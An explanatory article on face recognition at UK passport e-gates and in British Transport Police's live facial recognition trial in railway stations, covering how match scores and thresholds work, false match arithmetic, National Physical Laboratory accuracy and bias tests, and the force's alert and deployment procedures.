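# Face recognition alerts and automatic redirection in airports and railway stations

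## Face recognition in airports and stations: the basic parts

Face recognition is software that compares pictures of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Airports use it at automatic gates to check that a passport belongs to the traveller holding it. Police use it in railway stations to look for particular people among everyone who walks past. The software is much the same in both places, but the photographs and what happens after the comparison are different.

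Suppose a commuter gets off a train in London and crosses the station concourse, passing signs about face recognition and a bright yellow mast with cameras on it. For a few seconds she is in the zone of recognition, the area where the cameras capture faces. A computer compares her face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. If it finds a possible match, an officer receives an alert with her picture and the one from the watchlist, and decides whether to approach her. Otherwise, the computer deletes the data it took from her face and she carries on. These details come from British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), the rules for a trial by the force that polices Britain's railways.

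At passport control in Manchester, an arriving passenger puts his passport on a reader and looks into a camera. The machine reads the photograph in the passport's chip and compares it with his face. If the two match and there is no other problem, the gate opens automatically. If the machine does not recognise him, according to Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates*, he goes to an officer of Border Force, the agency that staffs British passport control. A witness who used to make such checks by hand told a UK parliamentary committee that the gates had taken over much of that work.

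### From a face to a score

The College of Policing, which writes professional guidance for police in England and Wales, divides a live search into six stages: compiling the watchlist, capturing images, detecting the faces in them, extracting features, comparing those features with the watchlist, and matching. A passport gate goes through nearly the same stages, but it reads one photograph from the passport's chip instead of compiling a watchlist.

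The two settings differ most in how easily cameras can capture a face. A passenger at a gate stops and faces the camera, while a commuter may be eating, looking at the floor or walking behind somebody taller. According to British Transport Police, the cameras typically need between 20 and 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes, with the face turned towards the lens as in a passport picture. An ordinary two-megapixel camera can capture that much detail for at most three or four people side by side. The recognition zone is therefore usually smaller than the area the camera films, so a person can appear on the video without the software getting a usable picture of their face.

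The software turns each usable picture into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Current systems do this with a neural network, a program whose internal settings developers have adjusted using very large collections of photographs. The list commonly contains a few hundred numbers, and no single number corresponds to a simple feature such as the width of the nose. The templates are useful because training makes those from one person's photographs similar and those from different people's photographs different.

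The search compares templates and doesn't use the photographs themselves until an officer looks at an alert. Each algorithm has its own kind of template, according to College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), so a force that changes its algorithm has to generate every template again from the original images.

Comparing two templates gives a similarity score, a number for how alike the two faces are. One common method treats each template as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions and measures the angle between the arrows. For templates *a* and *b* the score is

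*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists together, number by number, and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. Suppliers often convert this to a scale of their own, so scores from different products cannot be compared directly. The score is also not a probability, so 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that the pictures show the same person.

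The operator sets a match threshold, *t*, and the software reports a match only when the score, *s*, is at or above *t*.

An invented example shows why the threshold is hard to set. A passport gate has a threshold of 0.60. A woman's face scores 0.72 against her passport photograph, and the gate opens. On her next trip, she is ill and does not look straight at the camera, so she scores 0.57 and the gate stays shut. Her sister then borrows the passport, scores 0.63 and gets through. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would stop the sister but still reject the woman when she is ill. Lowering it to 0.55 would admit the woman both times, but also her sister. No threshold gets all three attempts right, because the sister's score is higher than the woman's score when she was ill.

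Better software and better pictures make such overlaps rarer. Where they remain, somebody has to choose which mistake to accept. The British government guide *Police use of facial recognition* leaves that choice to the police who use the system, subject to their duty to treat people equally.

### Checking one photograph, searching many

The passport gate performs verification, or one-to-one comparison, by checking a live face against one stored photograph. The traveller in effect claims to be the person in the passport, and the machine tests that claim. Face unlock on a phone works the same way.

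The station camera performs identification, or one-to-many comparison. The commuter has not claimed an identity, so the software compares her template with every template on the watchlist and produces an alert if any score reaches the threshold. British Transport Police expect their lists to hold from several hundred to a few thousand entries. If the list holds 2,000 photographs, the software makes 2,000 comparisons as the commuter crosses the concourse.

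The stored pictures also come from different sources. Travellers supply their own passport photographs for the purpose. According to British Transport Police's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment Stage 1* (2026), the pictures on the railway watchlist are normally custody photographs from the force's own records or, failing that, from the Police National Database. The senior officer in command must approve the use of any other kind.

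The same result therefore has opposite consequences at a passport gate and on a station concourse. Nearly everyone at a passport gate is carrying their own passport, so the software usually reports a match, and a failure to match causes trouble. On a concourse, a match brings an officer over, but the usual result is no match because nearly everyone there is absent from the watchlist.

The reversal comes from the purpose of the photographs, not their number. In October 2025 Border Force ran a three-week trial at Manchester Airport in which British travellers used the gates without showing a passport, and the system matched their faces against government databases. Without a document to identify which photograph to check, the system presumably had to pick the right record out of many, which would make the task closer to identification. A match still opened the gate because the databases held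 people entitled to enter, whereas a match against a watchlist of people the police want has the opposite effect.

### False matches and missed matches

The software can make two kinds of error. It makes a false match when it reports a match between two different people, and a missed match when it fails to report a match between two images of the same person. Technical reports use different names for these error rates in one-to-one checks and one-to-many searches. *Facial Recognition at a Crossroads* (Israel, 2020), a Canadian study of face recognition at borders, uses "false match rate" and "false non-match rate" for one-to-one checks, and "false positive identification rate" and "false negative identification rate" for one-to-many searches.

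At a passport gate, a false match lets someone in on another person's passport. Nobody is likely to notice, because the gate opens as usual. A missed match stops the passport's rightful owner, who notices at once and has to see an officer. Israel counts failures to get a decent picture as missed matches, which is sensible from the traveller's point of view because the gate stays shut either way.

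On the concourse, the error that comes to light is the false match, at least if somebody investigates it. The College of Policing distinguishes a "false alert", which an operator rejects after comparing the two pictures, from a "confirmed false alert", where the mistake emerges only after an officer has approached and spoken to the person. If the operator rejects the alert, the person may never know that it happened.

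When the system misses a wanted person on the concourse, it produces no alert, and no record distinguishes that person from the thousands of passers-by who correctly trigger none. To measure such misses, police put their own officers and staff on a test list, which they call a Blue Watchlist, send them through the zone of recognition and count how often the system recognises them.

The College illustrates the two rates with a simplified example. If ten people on the list walk past and the system correctly produces alerts for nine, its "true recognition rate" is 90%. If, for every 1,000 people who pass, it produces an alert for one person who is not on the list, its "false alert rate" is 0.1%. The first rate is a percentage of the listed people who pass and the second is a percentage of everyone who passes, so subtracting one from the other or averaging them into a single "accuracy" figure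 is meaningless.

Changing the threshold changes both error rates, at gates and on concourses, but the errors affect different people in each place. A higher threshold at a gate lets fewer impostors through but sends more honest travellers to the desk. On a concourse, it reduces false matches of passers-by but lets more wanted people get past.

### What can happen to the traveller

A result from the software matters to a traveller because of its possible consequences, listed below from mildest to most serious.

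| Consequence | What happens | Can a machine do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Message to staff | An alert reaches an officer or operator, who looks into it | Yes |
| Referral to a desk | A gate sends the traveller to an officer for a check by hand | Yes |
| Closed gate | The traveller cannot go any further by that route | Yes |
| Dispatch of police | Officers go to find the traveller and speak to them | In part: software can send the call, but officers have to respond |
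| Detention | An officer holds or arrests the traveller | No |

An automatic action is a consequence that the system carries out without a person's approval. Sending a message technically counts, but it doesn't affect the traveller unless somebody reads it and responds. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, told LBC that it switches on its fixed street cameras only when officers are present (*Thousands of Oxford Street Christmas shoppers could have faces scanned*).

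A closed gate and a referral usually occur together at passport control, because the gate stays shut and the traveller walks to the desk. This section lists them separately because a gate can stay shut when no officer is free, leaving the traveller to wait. A referral is also weak evidence that face recognition failed. Israel uses the term "operational rejection rate" for the share of travellers who end up in manual processing for any reason, including people who are not enrolled in the system and people an officer must see by law. Treating that rate as a measure of face recognition errors would overstate them.

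On the railway, a person assesses an alert before police respond to it. The College of Policing calls this assessment adjudication, and its purpose is to decide whether to approach the traveller. The officer compares the two pictures and considers whether poor light, a head covering or the algorithm itself could have produced the result. British Transport Police forbid any action on an alert alone, and their policy requires other grounds for an arrest, search or detention.

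These rules require an officer to decide whether to detain someone, but they don't ensure that the officer decides well. Under them, the software can keep a gate closed on its own but cannot detain or arrest anyone.

### Where the systems run in late 2026

The clearest British example on the railways is the British Transport Police trial. Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026) reported that it started at London Bridge on 11 February 2026, and it reached the Underground at Victoria on 11 August. According to British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, the cameras now rotate between Underground and main-line stations, and the trial runs until November. The cameras are installed temporarily on the concourse. When the software flags a possible match, an officer compares the pictures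 and decides whether to engage with the person, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

Border control has used the technology for longer and on a much larger scale. More than 270 automatic gates operate at British airports and ports. Border Force's operating rules, quoted in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2023) by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), define them as automated gates that compare a live photograph of the user with a stored image. The Home Office's *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* (2022) describes them as self-service gates that free officers for other work. Phil Douglas, the head of Border Force, wants almost everybody to go through some kind of gate, and the passport-free trial at Manchester was a step towards that.

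Boarding is a third use. Israel (2020) listed the departure gate, security checkpoints and the kerb outside the terminal as places face recognition was spreading to. He quotes a 2018 plan by the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports, for cameras that could cover the trip from reservation to boarding. A face check at boarding works like the passport gate, in that a passenger who is matched can board and one who isn't needs a member of staff.

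The police watchlist systems documented in British stations alert officers, who then approach people themselves. Automatic redirection, in which a machine sends a traveller somewhere else before anyone has looked, is established at gates. A station barrier that closed by itself on a watchlist match could use existing face recognition and would only need the watchlist system to be connected to the barrier. The British railway documents describe no such connection, and British Transport Police have committed to having a person decide.

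## Why a watchlist search produces false matches

A passenger who isn't on a watchlist of 2,000 photographs can be falsely matched with any of them, whereas a passport gate compares a traveller with only one photograph. This difference causes much of the trouble with watchlist searches. Checking 300,000 passengers against 2,000 photographs takes 600 million comparisons, so even an algorithm that hardly ever confuses two faces will confuse a few.

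### Many faces, many photographs

Let *f* be the chance that the software reports a match when it compares two different people, and *N* the number of photographs on the watchlist. A passer-by who isn't on the list avoids a false match only if all *N* comparisons come out correctly. If the comparisons were independent of each other, the chance of a false match for that person would be

*F* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* ≈ *N* × *f*

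The approximation works as long as *F*, the false match rate per passer-by, is small, so doubling the length of the list roughly doubles *F*. A crowd twice as large doubles the expected number of false matches without changing *F*. If *F* is 1 in 60,000, a crowd of 60,000 has about a 63% chance of producing at least one false match, and in a crowd of 300,000 it is almost certain.

The false alert rate is a figure per person, so a larger crowd changes it only if crowding spoils the pictures, whereas a longer watchlist raises it almost in proportion. The total number of false alerts depends equally on the size of the crowd and the length of the watchlist. British Transport Police write in their policy that the rate depends greatly on the number of people processed and less on the size of the watchlist, but the arithmetic doesn't support that.

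Raising the match threshold lowers *f*, and therefore *F*, but the system then misses some genuine matches. A longer list gives each passer-by more chances of a high score against a stranger's photograph, but it does not raise a wanted person's score against their own. An operator who lengthens the list must either accept more false matches or raise the threshold and miss more of the people listed.

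### What share of the alerts is correct

An officer who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. Let *p* be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, and *T* the detection rate, the share of those people whom the system recognises. Correct alerts then make up *pT* of all passers-by. Everybody else, a share of 1 − *p*, produces false alerts at the rate *F*. The share of alerts that are correct is

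*pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose 300,000 passengers cross a concourse and three of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises listed people 90% of the time and falsely matches 1 in 60,000 of the others. On average it produces 2.7 correct alerts and 5 false ones, so about 35% of its alerts are correct.

Now suppose the operator chooses a stricter threshold, which cuts the false match rate to 1 in 300,000 but also cuts the detection rate to 82%. The system now produces about 2.5 correct alerts and one false one, so 71% of alerts are correct. But it misses 18 of every 100 listed people who pass, up from 10. Whether the stricter threshold is better depends on who the listed people are.

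The table adds two more invented cases, in which the list becomes ten times as long.

| Case (300,000 passengers) | Listed people who pass | Detection rate | False match rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold and list | 3 | 90% | 1 in 60,000 | 2.7 | 5 | 35% |
| Stricter threshold | 3 | 82% | 1 in 300,000 | 2.5 | 1 | 71% |
| Longer list, added people stay away | 3 | 90% | 1 in 6,000 | 2.7 | 50 | 5% |
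| Longer list, added people pass as often | 30 | 90% | 1 in 6,000 | 27 | 50 | 35% |

A longer watchlist always produces more false alerts, but it lowers the share of alerts that are correct only if the added people are less likely to turn up than those already on it. A list of people who never use the station can produce only false alerts. British Transport Police therefore have a good reason to limit their lists, as they normally do, to people they suspect of being near the deployment.

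These results are averages, so if five false alerts are expected in a day, two or eight would not be unusual. In a real station, nobody knows *p*, because missed matches leave no record. Police can count the alerts that turned out to be correct, but the algorithm's test results alone are not enough to predict what share will be correct.

### Two ways to state a false alert rate

In the original example, 5 of the 300,000 passengers scanned trigger false alerts, or about 0.0017%. There are 7.7 alerts in total, so 65% of alerts are false. Both figures are correct, but a supplier would presumably quote the lower figure and a campaigner the higher one.

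The number of false matches per face scanned is the better measure of the risk to a passenger who isn't on the list. It also allows a fair comparison between two algorithms, provided they search lists of the same length. The share of alerts that are false matters to an officer deciding how far to trust the next alert, and to anyone asking how often people flagged to the police are the wrong people.

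Police guidance uses the first measure. British Transport Police suggest that the false alert rate should be 0.1% or less in most situations, and the College of Policing expects every force to set a target. In the example, a rate of 0.1% would mean 300 false alerts and 2.7 correct ones. The trial would meet the British Transport Police figure even though fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct.

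British Transport Police calculate the false alert rate twice, once from the software's alerts and again after the operator has dismissed those that look wrong. If an operator dismissed four of the five false alerts in the example and none of the correct ones, the second rate would fall to 1 in 300,000, and about 73% of the remaining alerts would be correct. A published rate therefore means little unless the force states which of the two it is.

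In its *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026), British Transport Police commits to publishing, for each deployment, the watchlist size, the threshold, the numbers of true and false alerts and an estimate of the faces scanned. Readers can work out both measures from those figures.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test of NeoFace

The main independent source of detection and false match rates for British police is the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. Its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested version 4 of NeoFace, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using at the time.

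The researchers collected their data in July and August 2022 at five real police deployments: three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. They recruited 405 volunteers, mostly through agencies for film extras; the teenagers were police cadets. The volunteers walked repeatedly through the zone of recognition among the ordinary crowd. After each walk, staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge to record who had passed and when. The researchers recorded about 4,000 walks in total.

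They then replayed the video to the software with watchlists of their own. To measure detection, they put the volunteers' photographs on the list. To measure false matches, they left the volunteers off and searched their faces against about 178,000 police custody photographs of other people. Mansfield chose a list far longer than any operational one had been so that there would be enough errors to count. He then estimated the false match rate for lists of 10,000 and 1,000 photographs by scaling the measured rate down in proportion to list length, using the rule *F* ≈ *N* × *f*.

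| Match threshold | Listed people recognised | False match rate, 178,000 photographs | Estimate for 10,000 | Estimate for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 0.007% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 0.003% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 0.002% |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% | 0.002% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | under 0.004% | under 0.001% |

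At its default threshold of 0.60, and with the looser face detection settings that let it use more of the doubtful pictures, NeoFace recognised 89% of listed people. It falsely matched about 1 passer-by in 6,000 when the list held 10,000 people, and about 1 in 60,000 when it held 1,000. Earlier versions did much worse in police trials between 2016 and 2019, recognising about 72% of listed people and falsely matching about 1 passer-by in 1,000 with lists of 2,000 to 4,000.

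The false match rates are based on only a few events. At a threshold of 0.60 there were ten false matches in 4,000 walks, or twelve with the looser settings. At 0.62 there were two, both from the same person. In a separate search with still photographs, one volunteer scored above 0.6 against five different people, and the researchers could not find out why. Errors like these are not independent of one another, although the simple formula assumes they are. Most passers-by face a below-average risk, while a few people may trigger false alerts wherever they go.

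The volunteers were also told to walk through the zone without looking down at their phones, so the detection rates apply to people whose faces the camera could reasonably see. The test did not cover a wanted person who keeps their head down, deliberately or not.

### Ethnicity, sex and age

At low thresholds, NeoFace falsely matched Black volunteers far more often than others. At a threshold of 0.56, it falsely matched 33 people, of whom 22 were Black, 8 Asian and 3 white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks and Black volunteers 29%. Mansfield found this difference statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The 33 people included 16 women and 17 men.

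At 0.60 the difference by ethnicity was no longer significant, and he classed the system as equitable. But with the looser settings, only seven people had a false match at 0.60, four of them Asian, three Black and none white. That is too few people to establish a difference between groups or to rule one out.

The makeup of the watchlist also affects who gets false matches. Mansfield estimated that with a list of 10,000 people with the same ethnic mix as the Metropolitan Police's arrests, and a threshold of 0.56, Black women would have a false match about once in 920 passes and white men once in 5,800. With a list of 1,000 modelled on arrests in South Wales, white men had the highest rate, about 1 in 32,000, against 1 in 84,000 for Black men. The estimates for white men are based on very little data, but the reversal is plausible. People tend to resemble others of their own sex and ethnicity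 more than other people, so a list with more white men gives a white passer-by more chances of a false match.

Missed matches followed a different pattern. At 0.60, NeoFace recognised 91% of Asian, 89% of white and 86% of Black volunteers, and 90% of men and 87% of women. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the result for Black women, 83%, was very close (p = 0.051, with a cut-off of 0.05). Age did make a significant difference, with the software recognising 84% of those under 21 and 93% of those over 42. Most of the youngest volunteers had attended on the most crowded day, so age was probably not the only cause.

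The police forces' summary, in the Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, emphasises that at some settings the differences in these results are not statistically significant. Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, replied that the study confirmed significant race and sex biases, which the police could reduce but not eliminate by changing the settings. Both are fair descriptions of the ethnicity data, but the false match counts for NeoFace give little support to the group's claim of sex bias.

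### Why the threshold is 0.64

Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where operations allowed it, and British Transport Police chose 0.64. In their assessment, they refer to the NPL study and explain that a lower threshold may increase false matches, while a higher one may reduce bias. The study recorded no false matches at 0.64, so it found no difference in false matches between groups at that threshold.

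The true rate of false matches could be above zero even though there were none in 4,000 walks. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of trials, which here is 0.075% for the list of 178,000. If the rate falls in proportion to list size, that limit would still allow two or three false alerts per 300,000 passengers with a railway list of 2,000 photographs. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because the walks came from only about 400 people.

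The higher threshold also misses more listed people. With the same face detection settings, NeoFace recognised 85% of them at 0.60 and 79% at 0.64. British Transport Police's choice of the higher threshold therefore protects more passers-by from false matches but, under the test conditions, misses roughly one listed person in five. That is defensible for a system that sends officers to speak to strangers, but the force would have less reason to choose it if its list contained only people who posed an immediate danger.

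### Later tests

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has since run the same videos through an algorithm from another supplier, Corsight, which scores matches on its own scale. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that at a threshold of 55, which some deployments have used, the algorithm recognised 89% of listed people and falsely matched 0.17% of passers-by against a list of 180,000. For a list of 18,000, the false match rate falls to about 1 in 5,700 passers-by.

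When both algorithms had a false match rate of 0.05%, Corsight recognised 87% and NeoFace 82%. This suggests some progress since 2022, though each false match rate is based on just two errors.

The National Physical Laboratory also found that raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved Corsight's false match rate. A force that doubled its watchlist would therefore have to raise the threshold by about 3.5 points to keep the same rate. Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 reduced the detection rate from 92% to 87%.

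Corsight had the same weakness as NeoFace at low thresholds. At a threshold of 40, with the full list, it falsely matched Black women on 10.2% of their walks and white women on 0.2%. Women overall had more false matches than men, unlike with NeoFace. At 55, only three people had false matches, again too few for a firm conclusion. The two tests also used almost the same group of volunteers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

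NPL's definition of "equitable" allows unequal risks as long as the difference has no noticeable effect on people, and this affects its verdict. At a threshold of 50 and with a list of 18,000, NPL expected a false match rate of 0.27% for Black women. That exceeds the guide figure of 1 in 1,000, so it judged the system not equitable. With a list of 1,800, the expected rate was 0.027% and NPL judged the system equitable, although the ratio between the rates for Black women and everyone else was unchanged.

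British police also use face recognition software to search still pictures in the Police National Database after an event, and this software has shown bias too. The National Physical Laboratory's *Cognitec NPL Equitability Report* (2025) covers its algorithm. In December 2025 the deputy head of Britain's data protection regulator said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier about historical bias in the algorithm. Ministers have asked the police inspectorate to investigate, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v5.5*. The software doesn't scan station crowds, so its error rates can't be applied directly to NeoFace or Corsight, but the case shows why a force has to test the particular algorithm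 it uses.

The largest international comparison comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that suppliers submit. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August 2026 that it had achieved top performance in the latest one-to-many results. The fuller version of the announcement, *IDEMIA Public Security reinforces leadership in trusted biometrics*, mentions a search collection of 12 million and more than 40% fewer errors with visa and border photographs than the company's 2025 entry. IDEMIA chose which of the results to report.

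According to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an NEC algorithm in an earlier round of NIST's testing missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 searches. On the streets of London and Cardiff, another version of NEC's software missed 11%, even with its looser settings.

Better photographs account for much of that gap. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates to mugshots of cooperative people, taken with a photographer present, and warns that accuracy declines in other conditions. In an older comparison in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate when matching a carefully posed picture with a visa photograph, but none reached 99% when matching an unposed picture with one from a kiosk.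 The centre also reports that the most accurate one-to-many algorithms in NIST's 2019 tests had "undetectable" differences in false matches between demographic groups. That is an encouraging sign of what good software can do, but those tests were not live searches of a crowd.

### Crowds, light and old photographs

Crowding mainly causes missed matches. When more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the cameras, NeoFace recognised 85% of the listed volunteers, compared with 91% at quieter times. Crowding affected shorter volunteers most, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. On the busiest day, the software recognised 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of the taller ones.

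A station can try to guide people through a narrower space so that the cameras see each face. British Transport Police point out that people may then bunch together and hide those behind them. A crowd also gives the computer more faces to process. If it falls behind, it may skip video frames and miss somebody who was clearly visible for a moment. The force warns that crowding can produce more false alerts too.

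Camera angle matters because watchlist pictures usually show the face from the front. During the Cardiff deployment, the cameras failed when the temperature reached 33 °C. The police replaced them with a single camera, which captured smaller faces at a worse angle, and recognition fell sharply. Mansfield's team restored it by letting the software accept such pictures. After a similar change in London, the software found more people on the watchlist but also produced more false matches, because some of the extra faces were poor quality.

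In the NPL tests with still photographs, no threshold could have separated all the genuine matches from all the false ones. Even leaving aside a pair of identical twins, 13 of about 4,000 genuine matches scored lower than the highest score between two different people. Most of the 13 had reflections, shadows or spectacle frames across the eyes; strong sunlight casts shadows there and reflects off glasses. The twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, so a threshold of 0.64 would still allow a false match for someone whose identical twin was on the list.

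A poor watchlist photograph can cause more false alerts than a poor camera image, because the software compares it with everyone who passes. Previous deployments had shown that such photographs tend to cause false alerts, so Mansfield left out about 2,000 custody images that the software would not accept at its normal settings, such as faces in profile. Police may also list several photographs of the same person to improve the chance of recognising them. Each photograph adds another comparison for every passer-by, so the formula uses the number of photographs rather than the number of people.

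The largest gap in the British evidence concerns the age of the photographs. NPL photographed its volunteers within a day or two of filming them, whereas a custody photograph may be years old when its subject walks through a station. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) lists ageing, along with injury and poor images, among the main causes of the errors that remained in its searches. Mansfield acknowledges that older photographs would probably lower the detection rate, so the 79% that NeoFace achieved at a threshold of 0.64 may be too high for a real watchlist.

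## How a railway station alert reaches an officer

Alerts in a railway station should be rare at a threshold of 0.64. The person who triggers one may be out of sight within seconds, so British Transport Police decide most of the procedure before they switch the cameras on.

### Permission and the watchlist

An officer who wants to use the cameras at Euston, for example, applies in writing to an authorising officer, normally a superintendent or above. Under British Transport Police policy, the authorising officer checks that crime data or intelligence supports the choice of station, and must refuse if less intrusive policing would be enough. The force's data protection assessment lists alternatives to consider, such as putting more officers on the concourse or searching recorded footage afterwards. If none of them would be enough, the authorising officer must still weigh the likely benefit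 against the effect on everyone whose face the cameras will scan.

In an emergency, such as an imminent threat to life, an inspector can authorise the deployment. A superintendent must then be told as soon as practicable and decide whether it should continue, change or stop.

Staff build the watchlist no more than 24 hours before the deployment, and the force's head of intelligence or a deputy approves it. It can include people wanted by the courts or for questioning about serious offences and offences against victims. For lesser offences, the force lists only people sought over domestic violence or violence against women and girls. It also lists people on bail or under a court order if they live or offend in the area and have a condition that officers can check. One example in the policy is a football supporter who is banned from travelling to matches abroad and might turn up at St Pancras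 International before a match. The force left missing people off its lists when the trial began.

The policy sets no maximum length for a watchlist. Staff must keep the list as short as the purpose allows and have enough trained officers available to handle the alerts it may produce. This is sensible, but it gives the authorising officer a lot of freedom, because nobody can predict exactly how many alerts a list will produce.

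Staff test the equipment at a police site and again at the station before the public walks past. The Blue Watchlist volunteers then make their test walks through the zone of recognition. These walks are the force's only direct check on missed matches.

### From the alert to the approach

The force puts up signs and publishes the date and station in advance, and commanders must brief officers that they have no power to make anyone walk through the zone. These measures let passengers avoid a scan, including anyone who knows that the police want them.

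An alert shows the two pictures and why the person is on the list. It goes to the operator monitoring the system and can also go to engagement officers, who carry mobile devices on the concourse. The operator has taken the supplier's course and can dismiss an alert that looks wrong. If the operator thinks it may be right, an engagement officer makes the final decision on whether to approach the person.

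Comparing the camera picture with the watchlist picture helps the operator judge whether the software has found the right person. British Transport Police (2026) describe a different check, in which the officer compares the camera picture with the person in front of them. This tells the officer that they have stopped the passenger who set off the alert. It doesn't show that the passenger is the person on the watchlist, because a wrongly matched passenger will also look like the camera picture, which was taken of them.

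The policy sets no minimum time for the review and does not require two people to agree. An alert "should not automatically lead to engagement", but officers are generally expected to approach the person if the review and a risk assessment support it. Reviewers can miss a wrong match, as they did in 2024 when Metropolitan Police officers stopped Shaun Thompson after the software matched him with a picture of his brother, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

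Engagement officers may be in plain clothes but must identify themselves as police. They need no special legal power to ask questions, and refusing to give a name is not in itself a crime. An alert alone is not enough for an arrest, so the officer has to look for other grounds, for example by checking the person's identity.

British Transport Police make an exception for urgent cases. If the person refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes that waiting would be a mistake, the officer may use their powers first and complete the checks as soon as possible afterwards. The officer must still be able to justify the arrest in law. But the rule against acting on an alert alone can protect a wrongly matched passenger less than it appears to, because the alert can affect how the officer interprets the passenger's behaviour. If the passenger is late for a train, ignores the officer and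 walks faster, this may look to the officer like a wanted man trying to get away.

The force relies on these human decisions when it describes the system as not fully automated, a description that has legal consequences.

### Records and deletion

After speaking to the person, the officer tells the operator what happened. The operator logs every alert, and a central register records the outcome along with the apparent age, sex and ethnicity of the people involved. Staff also take anyone they have spoken to off the watchlist, so that another officer does not approach the same person an hour later.

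| Material | When the force deletes it |
|---|---|
| Face data of people who cause no alert | Immediately |
| Watchlist | Within 24 hours of the end of the deployment |
| Face data connected with an alert | Within 24 hours, unless needed as evidence or for a complaint |
| Ordinary video from the cameras | Within 31 days, with similar exceptions |

The short limit on how long alerts are kept protects privacy but makes mistakes harder to study. The force has up to 31 days to review a deployment, but unless reviewers look at an alert within a day, they may no longer have the watchlist and face data behind the match, only the log and the ordinary video. A passenger who complains the following week could have the same problem.

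### Who can stop a deployment

British police call their levels of command Gold, Silver and Bronze. The Gold commander, a superintendent or above, has overall responsibility. Gold appoints the other commanders, adopts the risk assessment and makes sure operators and engagement officers are trained. The Silver commander, an inspector or above, runs the deployment and checks that staff respond properly to alerts. A Bronze commander directs the officers at the station.

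Silver has the power to suspend or end a deployment. An operator who thinks the software is behaving oddly reports it to Bronze, who passes the report on if necessary. Bronze normally has to be at the station, but the policy does not require this of Silver, who may therefore be relying on a colleague's account of what is happening.

Gold may also act as the authorising officer, in which case the same person decides that a deployment is justified and then commands it. The policy requires someone to notify a chief officer beforehand but does not require a second approval.

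Silver must halt the deployment where necessary if the system seems to be working badly, for instance if it keeps flagging people of one ethnic group. This safeguard depends on the system producing alerts. A commander can notice a suspicious pattern in twenty false alerts, but nothing would seem wrong if the system missed nearly everyone it should find.

### Where a busy station causes trouble

According to the policy, crowds can cause errors and slow the processing of each face. The delay matters because staff still have to find the person after the alert. The force measures "recognition time", the average time between a face appearing in the zone and the alert. The force sets no limit in seconds but requires this time to be short enough for officers to respond before the person has gone too far.

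Suppose the software takes 2 seconds, the operator 8, and the engagement officer another 5 to look at the pictures and start moving. In those 15 seconds, a passenger walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 21 metres, which in many stations is enough to reach an escalator or ticket barrier. All three stages may take longer in rush hour, since the computer has more faces to process, the operator may have more alerts, and the officer has to find one person in a denser crowd.

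British Transport Police try to keep alerts manageable mainly through planning. Commanders should consider how busy the zone will be when deciding how many officers to send, and a long watchlist may produce more alerts than those officers can manage. The policy gives no ratio of officers to passengers or expected alerts, so its usefulness depends on the commander's judgment on the day.

### One alert in half a million faces

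Between February and July 2026, the force held 18 deployments and scanned more than 500,000 faces, Biometric Update reported. The system produced one alert, which was false, and face recognition did not lead directly to any arrests. The false alert had happened by late June, when Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported more than 330,000 faces scanned.

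Hiring and running the equipment for the trial cost £320,790, or about £17,800 per deployment, according to CNews' *Испытание ПО для распознавания лиц полицией провалилось* (2026), a Russian account based on the Guardian's reporting. It lists nearly 100 hours of work separately, which suggests that officers' pay was an additional cost. These were probably hours with the cameras running, since 100 hours of staff time would be only five or six hours per deployment for the whole team. If so, the cameras scanned more than 80 faces a minute on average.

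This is good evidence that false alerts were rare. Under the force's guide figure of 0.1%, up to 500 would have been acceptable. One false alert is too few to give an exact rate, but even allowing generously for chance, the true rate under these conditions is unlikely to exceed about 1 in 90,000. That fits the National Physical Laboratory's test, in which NeoFace made no false matches at a threshold of 0.64.

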